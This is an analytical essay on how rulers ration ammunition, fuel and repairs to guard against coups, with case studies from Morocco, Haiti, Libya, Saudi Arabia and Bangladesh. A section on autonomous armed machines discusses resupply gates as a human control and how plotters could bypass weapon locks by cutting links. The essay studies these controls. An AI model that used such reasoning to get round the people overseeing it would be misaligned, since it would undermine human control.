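# Control of ammunition, fuel and repair as a guard against coups, and as a limit on autonomous forces

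## Why armies depend on supply and why rulers ration it

An army without ammunition, fuel and working parts cannot fight for long, so some rulers who feared their own soldiers have kept regular units short of supplies or put the stores in the hands of troops they trusted more. This is one of many protections against coups. A newer question is whether refusing to rearm, recharge or repair a force of armed machines could stop someone from using it to seize power.

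### Coups and coup-proofing

A coup is a rapid, illegal seizure of state power by a group inside the state, usually from the armed forces. *Coup-Proofing and Civil War* (Sudduth 2016) distinguishes this from civil war, in which the government fights groups shut out of power. In a self-coup, a leader who already holds office seizes unlawful power, for instance a president who closes the legislature and rules by decree. Plotters in an ordinary coup have to worry about what the government's depots will issue to them, whereas a leader staging a self-coup is already at the top of the supply chain.

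Coups depend on speed. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, a study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, starts from the strategist Edward Luttwak's definition of a coup as infiltrating a small but critical part of the state and using it to push the government out of the rest. The plotters seize power quickly, and the remaining officials and the population then quickly accept them. The plotters don't have to defeat the whole army, and a few units near key buildings may be enough if everyone else stays out of it. Quinlivan counts 55 coup attempts in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, half of them successful.

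Coup-proofing is the set of actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup. Quinlivan finds the same five elements in all three countries he studies. One is special loyalty, which means that rulers fill the posts that matter in a coup with relatives, fellow tribesmen or people of the same faith. But the trusted group may be too small to fill the security forces. Syria's Alawites, the religious minority to which the ruling Asad family belonged, made up about 12 per cent of the population. Quinlivan calculates that if every Alawite man aged 20 to 39 had joined the security forces, there would have been 13.7 for every 1,000 Syrians, while keeping order by force during an internal conflict can take 20. A large field army is even harder to fill this way, because a community needs more than 70,000 members to provide 10,000 lower-ranking soldiers for a single division, even if every man of the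 right age serves. So a ruler with serious foreign enemies ends up arming people outside the groups he trusts.

Rulers therefore keep a parallel force, an armed body outside the regular army's chain of command that protects the regime from that army. It must be near the centres of government and well enough armed to fight disloyal units there, but it need not be able to win a civil war. Rulers also use overlapping security agencies to watch the officers and one another. Iraq's rulers learned the danger of relying on a single agency in June 1973, when their only security chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly succeeded in a coup.

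Quinlivan argues that technical expertise in the regular army also helps protect the ruler, even though it might be expected to make officers better plotters. A well-trained officer, in his account, works out what it would take to beat the parallel force and wants more units than an amateur would. He has to talk to more people to get them, which raises the risk that the security agencies will hear of the plot. The last element on the list is money to pay for the others.

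Rationing supplies is not among the five. Quinlivan mentions limits on fuel for Saudi training flights as an aside in his discussion of parallel forces. Sudduth's list of the usual methods includes rival forces, purges, frequent rotation of commanders and limits on joint training, but not rationing. Rationing may not be rare, but scholars have seldom studied its effects separately, so they are hard to distinguish from the effects of a ruler's other measures against coups.

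Sudduth also uses the term coup-proofing more narrowly than Quinlivan, for measures that reduce an army's ability to carry out a coup, but not for pay and privileges, which reduce its willingness. Rationing reduces ability, but it may leave willingness unchanged or even increase it, since officers who expect to lose resources have a reason to strike first.

### The guardianship dilemma

All these measures respond to what scholars call the guardianship dilemma. An army strong enough to protect a ruler can also remove him, so making it too weak to remove him may leave him unprotected. Sudduth describes this as a trade-off between protection by the military and protection from it.

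According to Quinlivan, Iraq under Saddam Hussein faced the dilemma in stages. When the war with Iran began in 1980, the Republican Guard, the regime's parallel force, was only one oversized brigade. By 1986 it had about seven brigades. In 1987 Saddam and his commanders, fearing they might lose the war, decided to turn the Guard into an offensive force, and it grew to 28 brigades. Saddam's home town of Tikrit and its network could not provide enough men for that many brigades, so the regime recruited from other communities and placed a high value on competence. After the Gulf War of 1991 it formed another unit, the Special Republican Guard, to protect the core of the regime from other forces, including the ordinary Republican Guard.

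Rationing looks like a way around the dilemma. A ruler cannot disband half his tank regiments and raise them again when an enemy invades, but he can lock up their shells until then. The army keeps its size and equipment, and he can wait to issue the ammunition that makes it dangerous. Whether this works depends on how quickly the ammunition can reach the troops in a war and how much they already have when a coup begins.

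### What a unit carries and what it must fetch

NATO's definition of military supply covers all the materiel and items that forces use for equipment, support and maintenance, as well as setting stock levels and distributing and replenishing goods. Maintenance means keeping equipment in working order or restoring it, which includes repair.

Armies hold ammunition in layers. The U.S. Army's *Munitions Operations* (2023), a manual for the officers who manage ammunition, starts with the combat load, the standard quantity that a weapon, or a vehicle and its ammunition carrier, is designed to hold. Transfer points behind the fighting units move often and store little. Supply points farther back receive, store and issue ammunition, and the depots behind them have more room and can do more maintenance. An older U.S. Army *Ammunition Handbook* lists about three days of ammunition at the forward supply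 points and up to ten days in the storage area in the corps rear.

A unit's forward stock is what it already holds, on board or in its own stores, and can use without anyone's consent. Its resupply interval is how long it can operate before it needs something from outside. *Future Army Brigades Will Fight for a Week Without Resupply, General Says* (2018) put that interval at about three days, depending on battlefield conditions, for an American brigade combat team, a formation of several thousand soldiers. The Army's head of logistics wanted to extend it to a week.

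Armies count stocks in days of supply. One day of supply is the amount a force expects to use in a day. *The Trouble with LOGSTATs* (Barron, 2025), an Army officer's article about supply reports, counts 350 cases of packaged rations as three days of supply for a battalion that eats two packaged meals and one cooked meal a day. For ammunition, the unit is rounds per weapon per day. Planners estimate use from tables of combat consumption rates, such as those in *FM 101-10-1*, an older American planning manual.

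A supply figure in days is therefore a forecast, and its accuracy depends on the estimate of daily use. The U.S. Army expects large-scale combat to double or triple normal consumption of munitions in some operations, which would reduce three days of supply to a day and a half or one day. A coup probably uses less ammunition than planned. If a column drives to the capital, surrounds a few buildings and hardly fires, a stock planned to last three days will last far longer.

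For ammunition the U.S. Army writes the sum like this:

$$\text{projected balance} = \text{balance} + (\text{resupply} - \text{expenditure})$$

Suppose an artillery battery has 600 shells, fires 200 a day and receives 150. Its stock falls by 50 a day, so it can keep firing at that rate for twelve days. If deliveries stop, it runs out in three days.

The resupply term in that formula already depends on permission. The U.S. Army sets a *controlled supply rate* for munitions when demand exceeds what the supply system can support, and a unit needs authority from the next higher headquarters to exceed its rate. This is a resupply gate, an arrangement under which a force can rearm, refuel, recharge or get repairs only if someone outside it agrees. American commanders use it to share out scarce shells. A ruler who distrusts his army could use the same paperwork to guard against a coup. But the permission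 comes from officers in the same chain of command, so the gate gives no protection if the next higher headquarters has joined the plot.

The paperwork is also less reliable than it looks. Barron trains units at Fort Irwin, the Army's desert exercise ground in California, and reports that they struggle to say accurately what supplies they have. A platoon that runs out of time to count reports "No change". Fuel is easy to miss because a clerk may record it as used once it is in a vehicle. An armoured battalion that has just refuelled has more than 24,000 gallons in its vehicles, and Barron wants companies to keep counting it. An outsider who audited only the depots and tankers would miss this fuel, which is what the vehicles would use in a coup.

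### Ammunition, fuel and repair

Supplies run down in different ways, so the effect of cutting them off depends on the supply. Troops use up ammunition by firing, so a force that isn't firing keeps what it has, but spent ammunition is hard to replace. The U.S. Army notes that most munitions can't be bought locally because of their military character, safety rules and the law. The remaining sources are captured stocks and friendly units.

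Vehicles burn fuel whenever they move, even if no one shoots, so a march on a distant capital can use a lot of it before the coup begins. But civilian fuel can replace a controlled military supply. Bulk petroleum is among the goods the U.S. Army most often expects to find where it operates, and mutineers can refuel at filling stations. Military fuel stocks can also be large. A 1993 rule set the safety stock at U.S. Department of Defense fuel depots at 5 days of normal demand at home and 15 overseas, on top of the ordinary working stock. The public grid can likewise replace a military supply of electricity, but a machine also drains its battery while it stands still, to run its sensors, computers and radios.

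Repairs are not needed at a steady daily rate. A vehicle may run for months or fail in the first hour, so a force that cannot get repairs loses its machines one at a time while the rest keep working. Denying most parts would therefore weaken it slowly. The exception is what NATO's glossary, *AAP-06* (2019), defines as a critical item, one whose lack or failure deprives the force of an operational capability essential to its mission. If a whole fleet depends on one such part, and the part wears out fast, denying it could work almost as quickly as denying fuel.

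### Withholding and custody

A ruler can ration supplies in two ways that are easy to confuse. He can withhold them from the regular units by issuing five rounds a man, filling aircraft tanks only a quarter full, or never buying the shells. Or he can give a trusted body custody of them, meaning physical control of the store, including its guards, keys and records. The shells may then be plentiful and a short drive from the barracks, but the regular units cannot get them unless that body releases them.

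Withholding reduces the forward stock before any plot begins, so it takes effect on the night of a coup without anyone having to act. But it also means that troops train less in peacetime and start any war short of supplies. Custody can leave the army much closer to readiness, but it works only if the guards refuse to release the supplies at the right moment and can hold the depot against the army.

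Custody of supplies also gives the custodian power. Syria's Defense Companies, a parallel force under President Hafez al-Asad's brother Rifaat, had first claim on the newest tanks and anti-aircraft missiles. When the president fell ill in late 1983, he came to suspect that Rifaat meant to succeed him, and from late February 1984 the Defense Companies and the units loyal to Hafez faced each other around Damascus for more than a month. First claim on tanks differs from custody of a depot, but it carries the same danger. In Quinlivan's account, other loyal forces blocked a quick seizure, so the contest lasted for weeks, long enough for supplies to matter. Rationing may be most effective where something else has already slowed the plotters.

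### Machines with recurring needs

During that stand-off, sheikhs of one Alawite sect reportedly told their followers to quit the Defense Companies. Soldiers can also stay in barracks or refuse to shoot. An autonomous force consists of armed vehicles, aircraft, vessels or robots that move, sense and fight with little or no human direction of each act. Such refusals can't restrain it, so anyone who wants a check on it has to find another way to impose one.

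Locking the trigger is the obvious way to control a weapon, but it fits an autonomous force poorly. Some nuclear weapons have coded locks, which suit arms that a government expects to use rarely, if ever, and only on a decision from the top. In an autonomous force, a locked machine could still block a road, and someone would have to approve each shot within seconds, over a radio link that an enemy can jam. If the machines hold fire whenever the link fails, a foreign army can disarm them by jamming it. If they fire anyway, plotters can bypass the lock by cutting the link. Approving a whole mission at once avoids the delay but leaves the lock open until the mission ends.

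Recurring needs may provide a better means of control. A machine has to refuel or recharge to keep moving, reload to keep shooting, and have parts replaced when they fail. Each of these requires a physical transfer, usually away from the fighting, where a person has time to check and to refuse. Refusal also works regardless of the machine's software or who commands it, since the machine cannot run on an empty battery.

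Whether a resupply gate can stop a force depends on how quickly it takes effect and who controls it. The speed is measured by the time to halt, which runs from when the gate closes until the force can no longer do its task. Three days of forward stock are more than enough to seize power in one night, but far too little to hold down a country afterwards. A president who controls the gate might be able to stop a rebellious general. In a self-coup, the president could use the same gate to cut off whoever resisted.

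## Regimes that kept regular forces short or gave the stores to loyal troops

Governments seldom announce that they keep their own soldiers short of ammunition. Outsiders learn of the practice mostly from foreign intelligence papers and passing mentions in scholarship on other subjects, so the quality of the evidence varies a lot from country to country.

### Saudi Arabia: fuel limits and distance

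Quinlivan says that the Saudi air force's fuel for training flights is limited, which keeps their range short. He gives this only one sentence and cites no source. He doesn't say who measures out the fuel or connect the limit to any particular plot. He was a senior analyst at RAND, an American research organisation, so the claim is more credible than rumour, but it still rests on his word alone.

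Some simple arithmetic gives an idea of what such a limit can do. An aircraft that has to fly out and come back can reach a distance of

$$r = \frac{F - R}{2c}$$

where $F$ is the fuel on board, $R$ is the reserve for landing and $c$ is the fuel burned per kilometre. Suppose a jet takes off with 4,000 kilograms of fuel, keeps 800 in reserve and burns 4 per kilometre. It can reach a target 400 kilometres away and return. With half the fuel on board the distance falls to 150 kilometres, a cut of more than half, because the reserve stays the same. But a pilot who doesn't plan to return can ignore the reserve and burn everything on the way out, which takes him 500 kilometres. So a fuel limit keeps an ordinary training flight close to home, but does much less against a pilot who means to defect or whose target is near the runway. It also fails if the ground crew join the plot and fill the tanks.

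Saudi Arabia relied more on geography. After a defence survey in 1974, the government decided to base the regular army in new military cities on the edges of the country, near invasion routes and trouble spots. Under a separate plan, it sent part of the National Guard, a parallel force, to Hufuf to protect the oil installations, and put the Guard's other large units in tribal areas around the capital. In Quinlivan's account, the Guard's garrisons at Jeddah, Riyadh and Ha'il stood between the capital and the army. By his figures, the Guard had eight brigades in 1998, three of them mechanised, and the army had nine. The Guard recruited from tribes that had stood by the kingdom's founder, Ibn Saud, during a revolt in 1929, whereas the army drew heavily on the Hejaz, a western region he had conquered.

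A rebel tank brigade would therefore have had to drive in from the border and get past the Guard, whereas a fighter pilot could fly over the Guard. This may be why the only supply limit Quinlivan mentions applies to aircraft.

### Telling rationing from ordinary shortage

An air force might also fly with partly filled fuel tanks to save money. Armies run short for many reasons unrelated to coups: the treasury is empty, officers sell the fuel, an embargo stops the spare parts, or nobody knows how to repair the trucks. One way to distinguish these from deliberate rationing is to check whether loyal units in the same country had what regular units lacked. A general shortage should affect every unit to some degree, so if the palace brigade has shells and the brigade on the border has none, someone chose to supply them unequally.

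The test has a weakness, because every army gives its best units better equipment, and a general may favour a brigade because he would send it into battle first. The evidence of deliberate rationing is stronger when the favoured unit guards the ruler rather than the frontier. It is stronger still when the ruler takes back supplies he had already issued, since a lack of money would not suddenly empty a unit's ammunition store.

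The Saudi fuel limit can't be tested by comparing loyal fighter squadrons with regular ones, because the parallel force was a ground force and had no fighter squadrons. Nigeria's air force left aircraft unrepaired in the 1980s and 1990s, under the military rulers Ibrahim Babangida and Sani Abacha. Some people blame fear of a coup, but corruption and sanctions could also have grounded the aircraft. Without evidence of an order to withhold repairs, or of a better-maintained squadron under trusted officers, that explanation is a rumour and Nigeria can't count as a case.

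### Morocco after the coup attempts of 1971 and 1972

Morocco is the best-documented case. King Hassan II survived two attempts on his life in thirteen months. On 10 July 1971, about 1,500 cadets from a school for non-commissioned officers attacked a reception at his palace at Skhirat with rifles and submachine guns and held him for more than two hours. According to the CIA's *National Intelligence Survey 48; Morocco; Armed Forces* (1973), a chapter that the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote, the cadets soon ran out of ammunition, lost their leader and went over to the king. On 16 August 1972, fighter jets from the air base at Kenitra fired on the airliner bringing him home from Paris, then strafed the airport and the palace at Rabat. The American analysts counted three attacking jets, while *The Role of the Royal Armed Forces (FAR) in Modern Morocco*, a paper from Spain's Elcano Royal Institute,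 puts the number at six.

Kenitra is only about 40 kilometres from Rabat, so a Saudi-style limit on fuel would not have protected the palace. The plotters also had high-level help, for which the government blamed General Mohamed Oufkir, the minister of defence and head of the armed forces under the king.

Hassan took direct command on 19 August and abolished both of Oufkir's posts. He also took away the army's ammunition. The U.S. State Department's *Analytical Summary*, a policy paper from the Nixon administration, lists this among his first responses, along with publicly scolding the armed forces and removing senior officers. The department's *Prospects for the Moroccan Monarchy* (1972), an estimate by the American intelligence agencies, reports signs that the scolding and the loss of ammunition had turned more officers against him.

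Both papers are good evidence that the withdrawal happened, since officials wrote them within months of the event and had no obvious reason to invent it. But they are largely the same source, because the summary draws on the estimate. Both also omit the details that would matter most: how much Hassan withdrew, which units lost it and how long he meant to keep it from them.

The Elcano Royal Institute reports that after the second coup attempt, the regime kept weapons and munitions in depots guarded by the Royal Gendarmerie, the country's main armed police force. It also cut back parades and manoeuvres, put them under close control or stopped them. In August 2000, Hassan's son Mohammed VI attended the first major manoeuvres with live ammunition in almost 30 years. The institute published its account about three decades after the coup attempts and gives no separate reference for the gendarmerie's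 role, so the custody arrangement is less certain than the withdrawal of ammunition from the units. But the long gap in major live-fire exercises is roughly what one would expect if the ammunition left the units in 1972 and came back only for particular purposes.

#### The gendarmes as custodians

The gendarmerie was an obvious choice as custodian. It had about 3,500 men, all volunteers, and admitted recruits by competitive examination. The intelligence agencies noted in 1972 that it had been treated better than the armed forces and had shown no disloyalty in either coup attempt.

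Until August 1972 the gendarmerie answered to Oufkir, the head of the armed forces. If its men had already held the ammunition, their orders would have come from the general whom the government accused of plotting the coup. Giving them custody could therefore protect Hassan only after he had removed the gendarmerie from the armed forces' command. According to a leaked American cable quoted in Al-Bab's *Wikileaks* (2010), the gendarmerie later had a chain of command separate from the army and air force, partly as a check against a coup, and its commander probably reported to the king in some direct way.

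Although the king distrusted his generals, he came to depend heavily on this same commander, who gained other powers over time. By the early 2000s the commander's force had taken over the king's personal security, and in 2001 the regime also gave it some 10,000 cases of suspected corruption to investigate.

The CIA survey lists ammunition stores in seven towns, and the army had troop concentrations in four of them: Taza, Meknes, Ksar es Souk and Sidi Ifni. A gendarmerie company might have as few as 30 men, and the whole force was about a fourteenth the size of the army. So few guards could raise the alarm and refuse to open the doors, but they probably could not have held a depot for long against a battalion from the same town.

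#### Was it poverty?

At first sight, the CIA survey seems to greatly strengthen the case for rationing. Army units kept no fuel beyond their day-to-day needs. They had no basic load, the ammunition a unit normally keeps so that it can start fighting without a delivery. They drew ammunition for normal use from small depots around the country, and in an emergency would have had to requisition the basic load from the main depots. Commanders often cut training short for lack of fuel or ammunition.

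Hassan's fear of his army could explain all of this, but so could a lack of money. The same analysts found shortages of mechanics, spare parts and trucks, and thought the supply system barely adequate in peacetime. They finished most of their research by November 1972 and had only fragments of information about what had changed since August. Much of what they described therefore probably dates from before Hassan withdrew the ammunition, and it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to him.

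Two details suggest that poverty was not the whole explanation. Morocco made small arms and ammunition and produced enough diesel for its own needs, so the country as a whole had not run out of these supplies. The gendarmerie's equipment was also in good condition and adequate for normal work, while the army's ranged from fair to poor. This comparison is only weak evidence, because a small police force with jeeps and motorcycles is much easier to maintain than an army with tanks from several countries. The stronger evidence is that Hassan took away ammunition the troops already had.

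#### An army at war

The restriction can't have applied everywhere for long. From 1975 the army fought the Polisario Front, which wanted independence for Western Sahara, and troops in the desert needed large amounts of live ammunition. Presumably the regime released it to units in the south and stayed careful about those near the capital, although none of the accounts describes such a rule.

The war also served part of the same purpose as rationing by moving soldiers away. According to the leaked cable, most of the forces were stationed far to the south, and no troop movement or exercise was allowed without the king's approval. During the fighting, according to the Elcano Royal Institute, governors and aides had to arrange a formal meeting with the king each time they wanted to set up an operation. A commander who wanted to march on Rabat would thus have needed permission to move as well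 as ammunition.

By January 2003 at least some weapons were back in ordinary barracks. That month the gendarmerie arrested an army sergeant who had stolen Kalashnikov rifles from the barracks at Guercif and meant to give them to an Islamist cell.

### Haiti: the arsenal at the palace

François Duvalier, who became president of Haiti in 1957, kept the country's main arsenal on the grounds of his palace in Port-au-Prince, according to *Current Assessment of Haitian Security Forces*, a 1969 CIA memorandum published by the U.S. State Department. The memorandum states the location as fact, but says that Duvalier was "reportedly" the only person with direct access and that trusted militiamen under his personal supervision "allegedly" guarded the arsenal. It also warns that the confusion inside his government made an authoritative assessment impossible.

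If the report is right, Duvalier, unlike Hassan, did not have to worry that a general in charge of the stores might change sides. But anyone who captured the palace would have had both the president and the ammunition.

Haiti's army had about 5,100 men, most of them untrained and poorly armed. About 2,000 served in three commands in the capital: the Presidential Guard, the Dessalines Battalion and the city police. Duvalier took personal command of all three in November 1966. The CIA's *The Haitian Government* (1969) confirms that the army's chief of staff had no authority over the palace guard or the army unit in the capital. The tactical units there had access to the best weapons. Most other soldiers served in companies, platoons and squads scattered among provincial towns and villages.

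The result of the test is mixed here. The troops Duvalier could watch directly were better equipped than the rest, as expected if he was rationing. But the militia he created as a counterweight to the army was also poorly supplied. Country Studies' *Army Politics* describes it as considerably larger than the army by 1962. In 1969, though, the CIA estimated that it had 5,000 to 7,000 members, only about half of them armed, and judged it unfit for major operations. In October 1968 Duvalier disarmed militia units in the northern city of Cap Haitien after reports that residents were unhappy with them. He seems to have distrusted anyone with a gun whom he couldn't watch. That fits a single arsenal beside his own residence better than a policy of arming the militia and keeping the army short.

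American policy explains part of the shortage. Time's *Haiti* reported that Washington had suspended aid, stopped sending arms, and demanded a weapon-by-weapon account of the $1.1 million worth of arms it had shipped since 1960 for the regular forces. The demand suggests some doubt about where the weapons had gone. By 1969 the United States no longer exported arms or ammunition to Haiti. The army had to commandeer transport, its ammunition had deteriorated, and only eight of the air corps' 18 aircraft could fly. An embargo and years of neglect would produce all of these problems without any plan to weaken the forces, so only the palace arsenal counts as deliberate control of supplies.

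### Libya: weapons in storage and weapons for the sons

Muammar Gaddafi seized power in 1969 with a group of officers who met little resistance. In August 1975, officers led by two members of his own ruling council tried to remove him, and much of his coup-proofing followed that attempt. According to Stöver (2021), in *Coup-proofing and Desertion*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, the regime often kept equipment that nominally belonged to the regular army in storage so that the troops could not turn it against Gaddafi. Stöver takes this claim from a 2013 work by Bassiouni and gives no dates or quantities, and the regime's motive is hard to establish from the outside.

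In the 1970s and 1980s Libya bought more vehicles than it had crews for, so it had to store some of them whether or not Gaddafi feared a coup. Oryx (2022), a website that tracks military equipment, describes self-propelled guns and rocket launchers that he bought in the 1970s for a world war against the United States and Israel that never came. Many of them had last moved in 1999, for a parade on the thirtieth anniversary of his revolution, and Libya had already put many of the systems in that parade into long-term storage.

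Ammunition was plentiful too. UNSMIL, the United Nations mission in Libya, counted some 440 army bunkers destroyed during the 2011 war, most of them by NATO. But armies everywhere keep reserves in central stores, and the number of bunkers does not show whether a regular battalion could draw ammunition from them.

The distribution of new weapons is much better evidence. After the embargoes ended, which Stöver dates to 1999, imported arms and training money went almost entirely to two brigades commanded by Gaddafi's sons Khamis and Saadi. KUNC's *Gadhafi's Military Muscle Concentrated In Elite Units* (2011), an American radio report that dates the end of sanctions to 2004, estimates that Khamis's 32nd Armoured Brigade had 4,000 to 5,000 men, with Russian-made tanks and rocket launchers. It puts the four elite brigades together at about 10,000 men. The analysts in that report thought Gaddafi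 kept the regular army weak because he feared a coup. Regular soldiers received some upgraded equipment but no training to use it. Stöver cites a report that they got only one uniform each and often wore civilian clothes.

Libya passes the test more clearly than any other country here, but only for the last decade or so of Gaddafi's rule. The embargo was over by then, and loyal and regular units depended on the same treasury, but the money went to the units under his sons. Before that, international sanctions and the loss of the Soviet Union as a supplier had worn down equipment throughout the armed forces, so the embargo may explain why a regular brigade had broken tanks in 1995. The evidence is also stronger that Gaddafi restricted what regular units were bought and how they were trained than that he withheld their ammunition. If he never bought them modern weapons, he had no need to keep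 modern ammunition from them.

### India and Iraq: guns, gunners and distance

British India restricted Indian soldiers' access to artillery after the rebellion of 1857, when Indian soldiers of the Bengal Army rose against their British officers. Control of magazines and guns had mattered from the start of the rebellion, most famously at Delhi. In 1859 the Peel Commission, which advised London on rebuilding the army, recommended that Europeans man nearly all the artillery. Indian gunners kept little beyond light mountain batteries for several generations.

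The British openly kept Indians out of the artillery, and this policy clearly passes the test because British units had the guns that Indian units lacked. It also gave more protection than locking a magazine, since rebels who broke into a store could take shells immediately but would need time to train gun crews. The policy therefore made guns harder to capture and less useful to rebels who did capture them. It controlled weapons and skills more than supplies, and an Indian infantryman with a rifle and a full pouch of ammunition could still fire it.

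Saddam Hussein seems to have guarded against coups in Iraq by methods other than rationing ammunition and fuel. White (2003), a former intelligence analyst writing days before the American invasion, argued in *The Complexities of a Military Coup against Saddam* that plotters would need secrecy, armoured units close to Baghdad and knowledge of where the leaders were, and would face several overlapping security forces. He thought that only the Republican Guard could provide enough strength for a serious coup, because the regular army was too far away. He did not list shortages of ammunition or fuel among the obstacles. The paper is short, so this omission isn't proof that there were none, but White had good reason to mention shortages if he knew of them.

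Saddam distributed heavy units unevenly. By Quinlivan's figures for 1998, the Republican Guard had six of Iraq's 24 divisions but five of the eleven armoured and mechanised ones. When the Guard's only brigade went to fight at the Iranian city of Khorramshahr in 1980, the regime sent one unit back to protect the capital. Loyalty alone did not bring good weapons, though. The Popular Army, the ruling Baath Party's own militia, may have reached 650,000 men during the war with Iran, but it remained lightly equipped and poorly trained. This evidence does not show that regular divisions lacked shells for their guns, so Iraq is, like the Saudi military cities, an example of control by distance and by parallel forces.

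### Other protections at the same time

There is some evidence that rulers in Saudi Arabia, Morocco, Haiti and Libya controlled supplies or equipment out of distrust, though in the Saudi case it is a single sentence. Each ruler was also doing several other things to the same army, so it is unclear what the supply controls achieved.

| Country | Control over supplies or equipment | Other protections |
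|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Fuel limits on training flights, start unknown | National Guard around the capital; army on the borders; tribal recruitment |
| Morocco | Withdrawal of ammunition in 1972, then gendarmerie custody | Purge of generals; break-up of brigades; promotion freeze until 1984; rival intelligence services |
| Haiti | Palace arsenal by 1969, start unknown | Purges from 1957; militia from 1958; closure of the military academy in 1961 |
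| Libya | Stored equipment, undated; new arms for the sons' brigades after 1999 | Informers; tribal appointments; rotation of commanders; four paramilitary forces |

In Morocco several changes came at almost the same time, so it is hard to tell whether keeping the army short of ammunition helped prevent a third coup attempt. The number of generals fell from 15 in June 1971 to four after the second attempt, through deaths in the fighting, executions and dismissals. After August 1972 the king also disbanded the infantry and armoured brigades and spread their battalions around the country. An officer considering a third attempt would have had no brigade to command, few senior colleagues to recruit and more people watching him.

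The American agencies expected a third attempt anyway. In 1972 they estimated that one attempt or another would probably succeed, yet Hassan was still king when he died in 1999. The locked depots may have helped him survive, but the U.S. State Department estimate also treated the loss of ammunition as a fresh grievance, so his survival doesn't show whether the measure did more to hinder plotters or to create them.

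The Libyan dates weaken the case that supply controls stopped the coup attempts. Stöver reports that Gaddafi faced no attempts after 1997 and that all the earlier ones had failed. New weapons began flowing to his sons' brigades only after 1999, so they can't explain why the attempts stopped. Storing the army's equipment might have helped, but nobody has dated it. Regular units also never trained above the level of a company, which is a fraction of a battalion, and never practised using tanks, artillery and infantry together. Even a battalion with full magazines would therefore have found it hard to carry out a coup. The lack of training also made the army less able to fight foreign enemies.

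Rulers also ration because they are already in danger. Hassan withdrew the ammunition after two attempts on his life. A simple count would probably find more coup attempts than average in countries that ration, which would make rationing look harmful. Studying only rulers who lasted for decades would make it look too effective, because a ruler who restricted ammunition and soon fell would leave little record of the policy. Isolating the effect of rationing would require an army whose access to ammunition changed while its commanders, pay and surveillance stayed the same.

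The end of the Moroccan restrictions is the closest thing to a test of whether they prevented coups, but it is a poor one, because the soldiers got their ammunition back just as they were given new reasons not to use it against the king. Mohammed VI brought back large live-fire manoeuvres in August 2000, promoted a number of officers the same month, and raised military pay the following January.

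## What happened when coups and mutinies tested these controls

Soldiers trying to overthrow a government have worked around a shortage of supplies in four ways. They have bluffed with weapons they could not fire, used a supply the government had not cut off, seized the stores, or had the support of the people in charge of the stores. In a few crises a lack of ammunition did hold back a force, sometimes the government's own.

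### Bangladesh, August 1975: tanks without shells

Sheikh Mujibur Rahman, the founding leader of Bangladesh, distrusted his army. To protect himself from it, he built up the Jatiya Rakkhi Bahini, a parallel force of about 25,000 men, and kept the army's tanks without ammunition. The tanks were a gift from Egypt that he had been reluctant to accept. All the tank ammunition was locked in an ordnance depot at Joydevpur, outside the capital, Dhaka, according to Mascarenhas's *Bangladesh A Legacy of Blood*, a journalist's history based largely on interviews with the plotters.

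Two majors, Farook Rahman and Abdur Rashid, planned to kill Mujib. Farook commanded the Bengal Lancers, the army's only tank unit, and Rashid, his brother-in-law, commanded an artillery regiment in the same cantonment. Farook first calculated that he would need more than a brigade to cover everyone who might resist, an estimate Quinlivan would expect from a trained officer. Instead of recruiting more people, he cut his targets to Mujib and two of Mujib's relatives, and counted on fear and confusion to keep everyone else in barracks. The Lancers already ran their tanks at night twice a month for training, so the noise on 14 August alarmed nobody.

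The restriction on ammunition applied only to the tanks. Rashid's artillery had plenty of shells, and he aimed six howitzers at the Rakkhi Bahini's barracks four miles away. The Lancers also had their personal weapons. Dhaka Tribune published soldiers' accounts of the men taking arms, ammunition and grenades before the tanks rolled out.

Accounts differ on the tanks' machine guns. Farook told Mascarenhas that the crews could not use those either, while an encyclopaedia article, *15 August 1975 Bangladeshi coup d'état*, says the 28 tanks had machine-gun bullets but no shells. The difference matters because a tank can kill soldiers in the open with its machine gun alone. Another story gives Farook's version some support, though he is also the source for it. He said that on the way out he stopped at a small ammunition depot, broke down the door with his tank's gun barrel, and looked for shells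 and machine-gun belts, but found nothing he could use.

Farook went ahead, bluffing. Only a handful of officers at headquarters knew that the tanks had no ammunition, and he thought even they could not be sure of it. Soon after five in the morning he lost touch with all but one of the tanks behind him, crashed through the wall of the Rakkhi Bahini compound and found 3,000 men lined up in six ranks with helmets, rifles and packs. He told his driver to pass within inches of them and to run them over if they attacked, his gunner to keep the gun pointed at them, and the others in the turret to look brave. The men did not move, and Farook left the other tank to watch them and drove on.

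At about the same time some 120 men reached Mujib's house in trucks, with one howitzer. They shot him with a submachine gun at 5.40 and killed most of his family. The howitzer crew fired eight rounds and missed the house every time. The killing needed only small arms, which the depot at Joydevpur did not control. The tanks were there to stop anyone from coming to Mujib's aid, which they could do without ammunition.

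#### The loyal force and its ammunition

The Rakkhi Bahini may have had no ammunition either. Naadir Junaid, a professor at Dhaka University, writes in The Business Standard's *Brutal killings and appalling inaction* that the force was temporarily keeping its arms and ammunition at Pilkhana, the headquarters of the Bangladesh Rifles, which guarded the borders. When its men went there to collect them on 15 August, the Rifles would not let them in. The Rakkhi Bahini's director was abroad, and Junaid thinks that his absence and the lack of weapons left the force unsure what to do.

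This is hard to reconcile with Farook's memory of 3,000 men equipped for battle. He may have exaggerated, since he looks better in the story if his opponents were well armed. But both accounts could be largely true, because men can parade with rifles but have few rounds for them. In that case, a force with little ammunition stood still in front of a tank that had none, and neither side knew how weak the other was.

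The Rifles' reason for keeping the gate shut is unclear. Their officers may have sympathised with the plotters, or they may have been waiting to see who won. The plotters had also sent a team to block the area around the barracks. This was the one place in Dhaka where custody of ammunition clearly kept a force from arming itself that morning, and it worked against the president. Keeping one force's ammunition in another's barracks can make each less dangerous to the ruler, but he then needs the cooperation of both in an emergency.

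#### The army hands over the shells

The plotters' tanks still had no shells after Mujib was dead, and the army's infantry could have moved against them. General Shafiullah, the army chief, told Ahmed and Manik in *Before and After August 15* that he had ordered Colonel Shafat Jamil, the commander of the Dhaka brigade, to send three battalions to stop the tanks. Jamil denied receiving any such order, and no battalion moved. When Shafiullah went to the brigade, he found that its troops and officers had sided with the plotters.

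Other accounts describe officers hesitating more than being won over. The Daily Star's *Shock, surprise unfolded*, which draws on witness depositions from the later murder trial, describes a debate at army headquarters in which a couple of senior officers wanted to act immediately and most preferred to wait. Sakhawat Hossain, then a young officer in the cantonment, recalls in Prothom Alo's *15 August 1975* that the army chief and his colleagues looked dazed and could not decide anything. He blames a weak command structure and old rivalries among three senior commanders.

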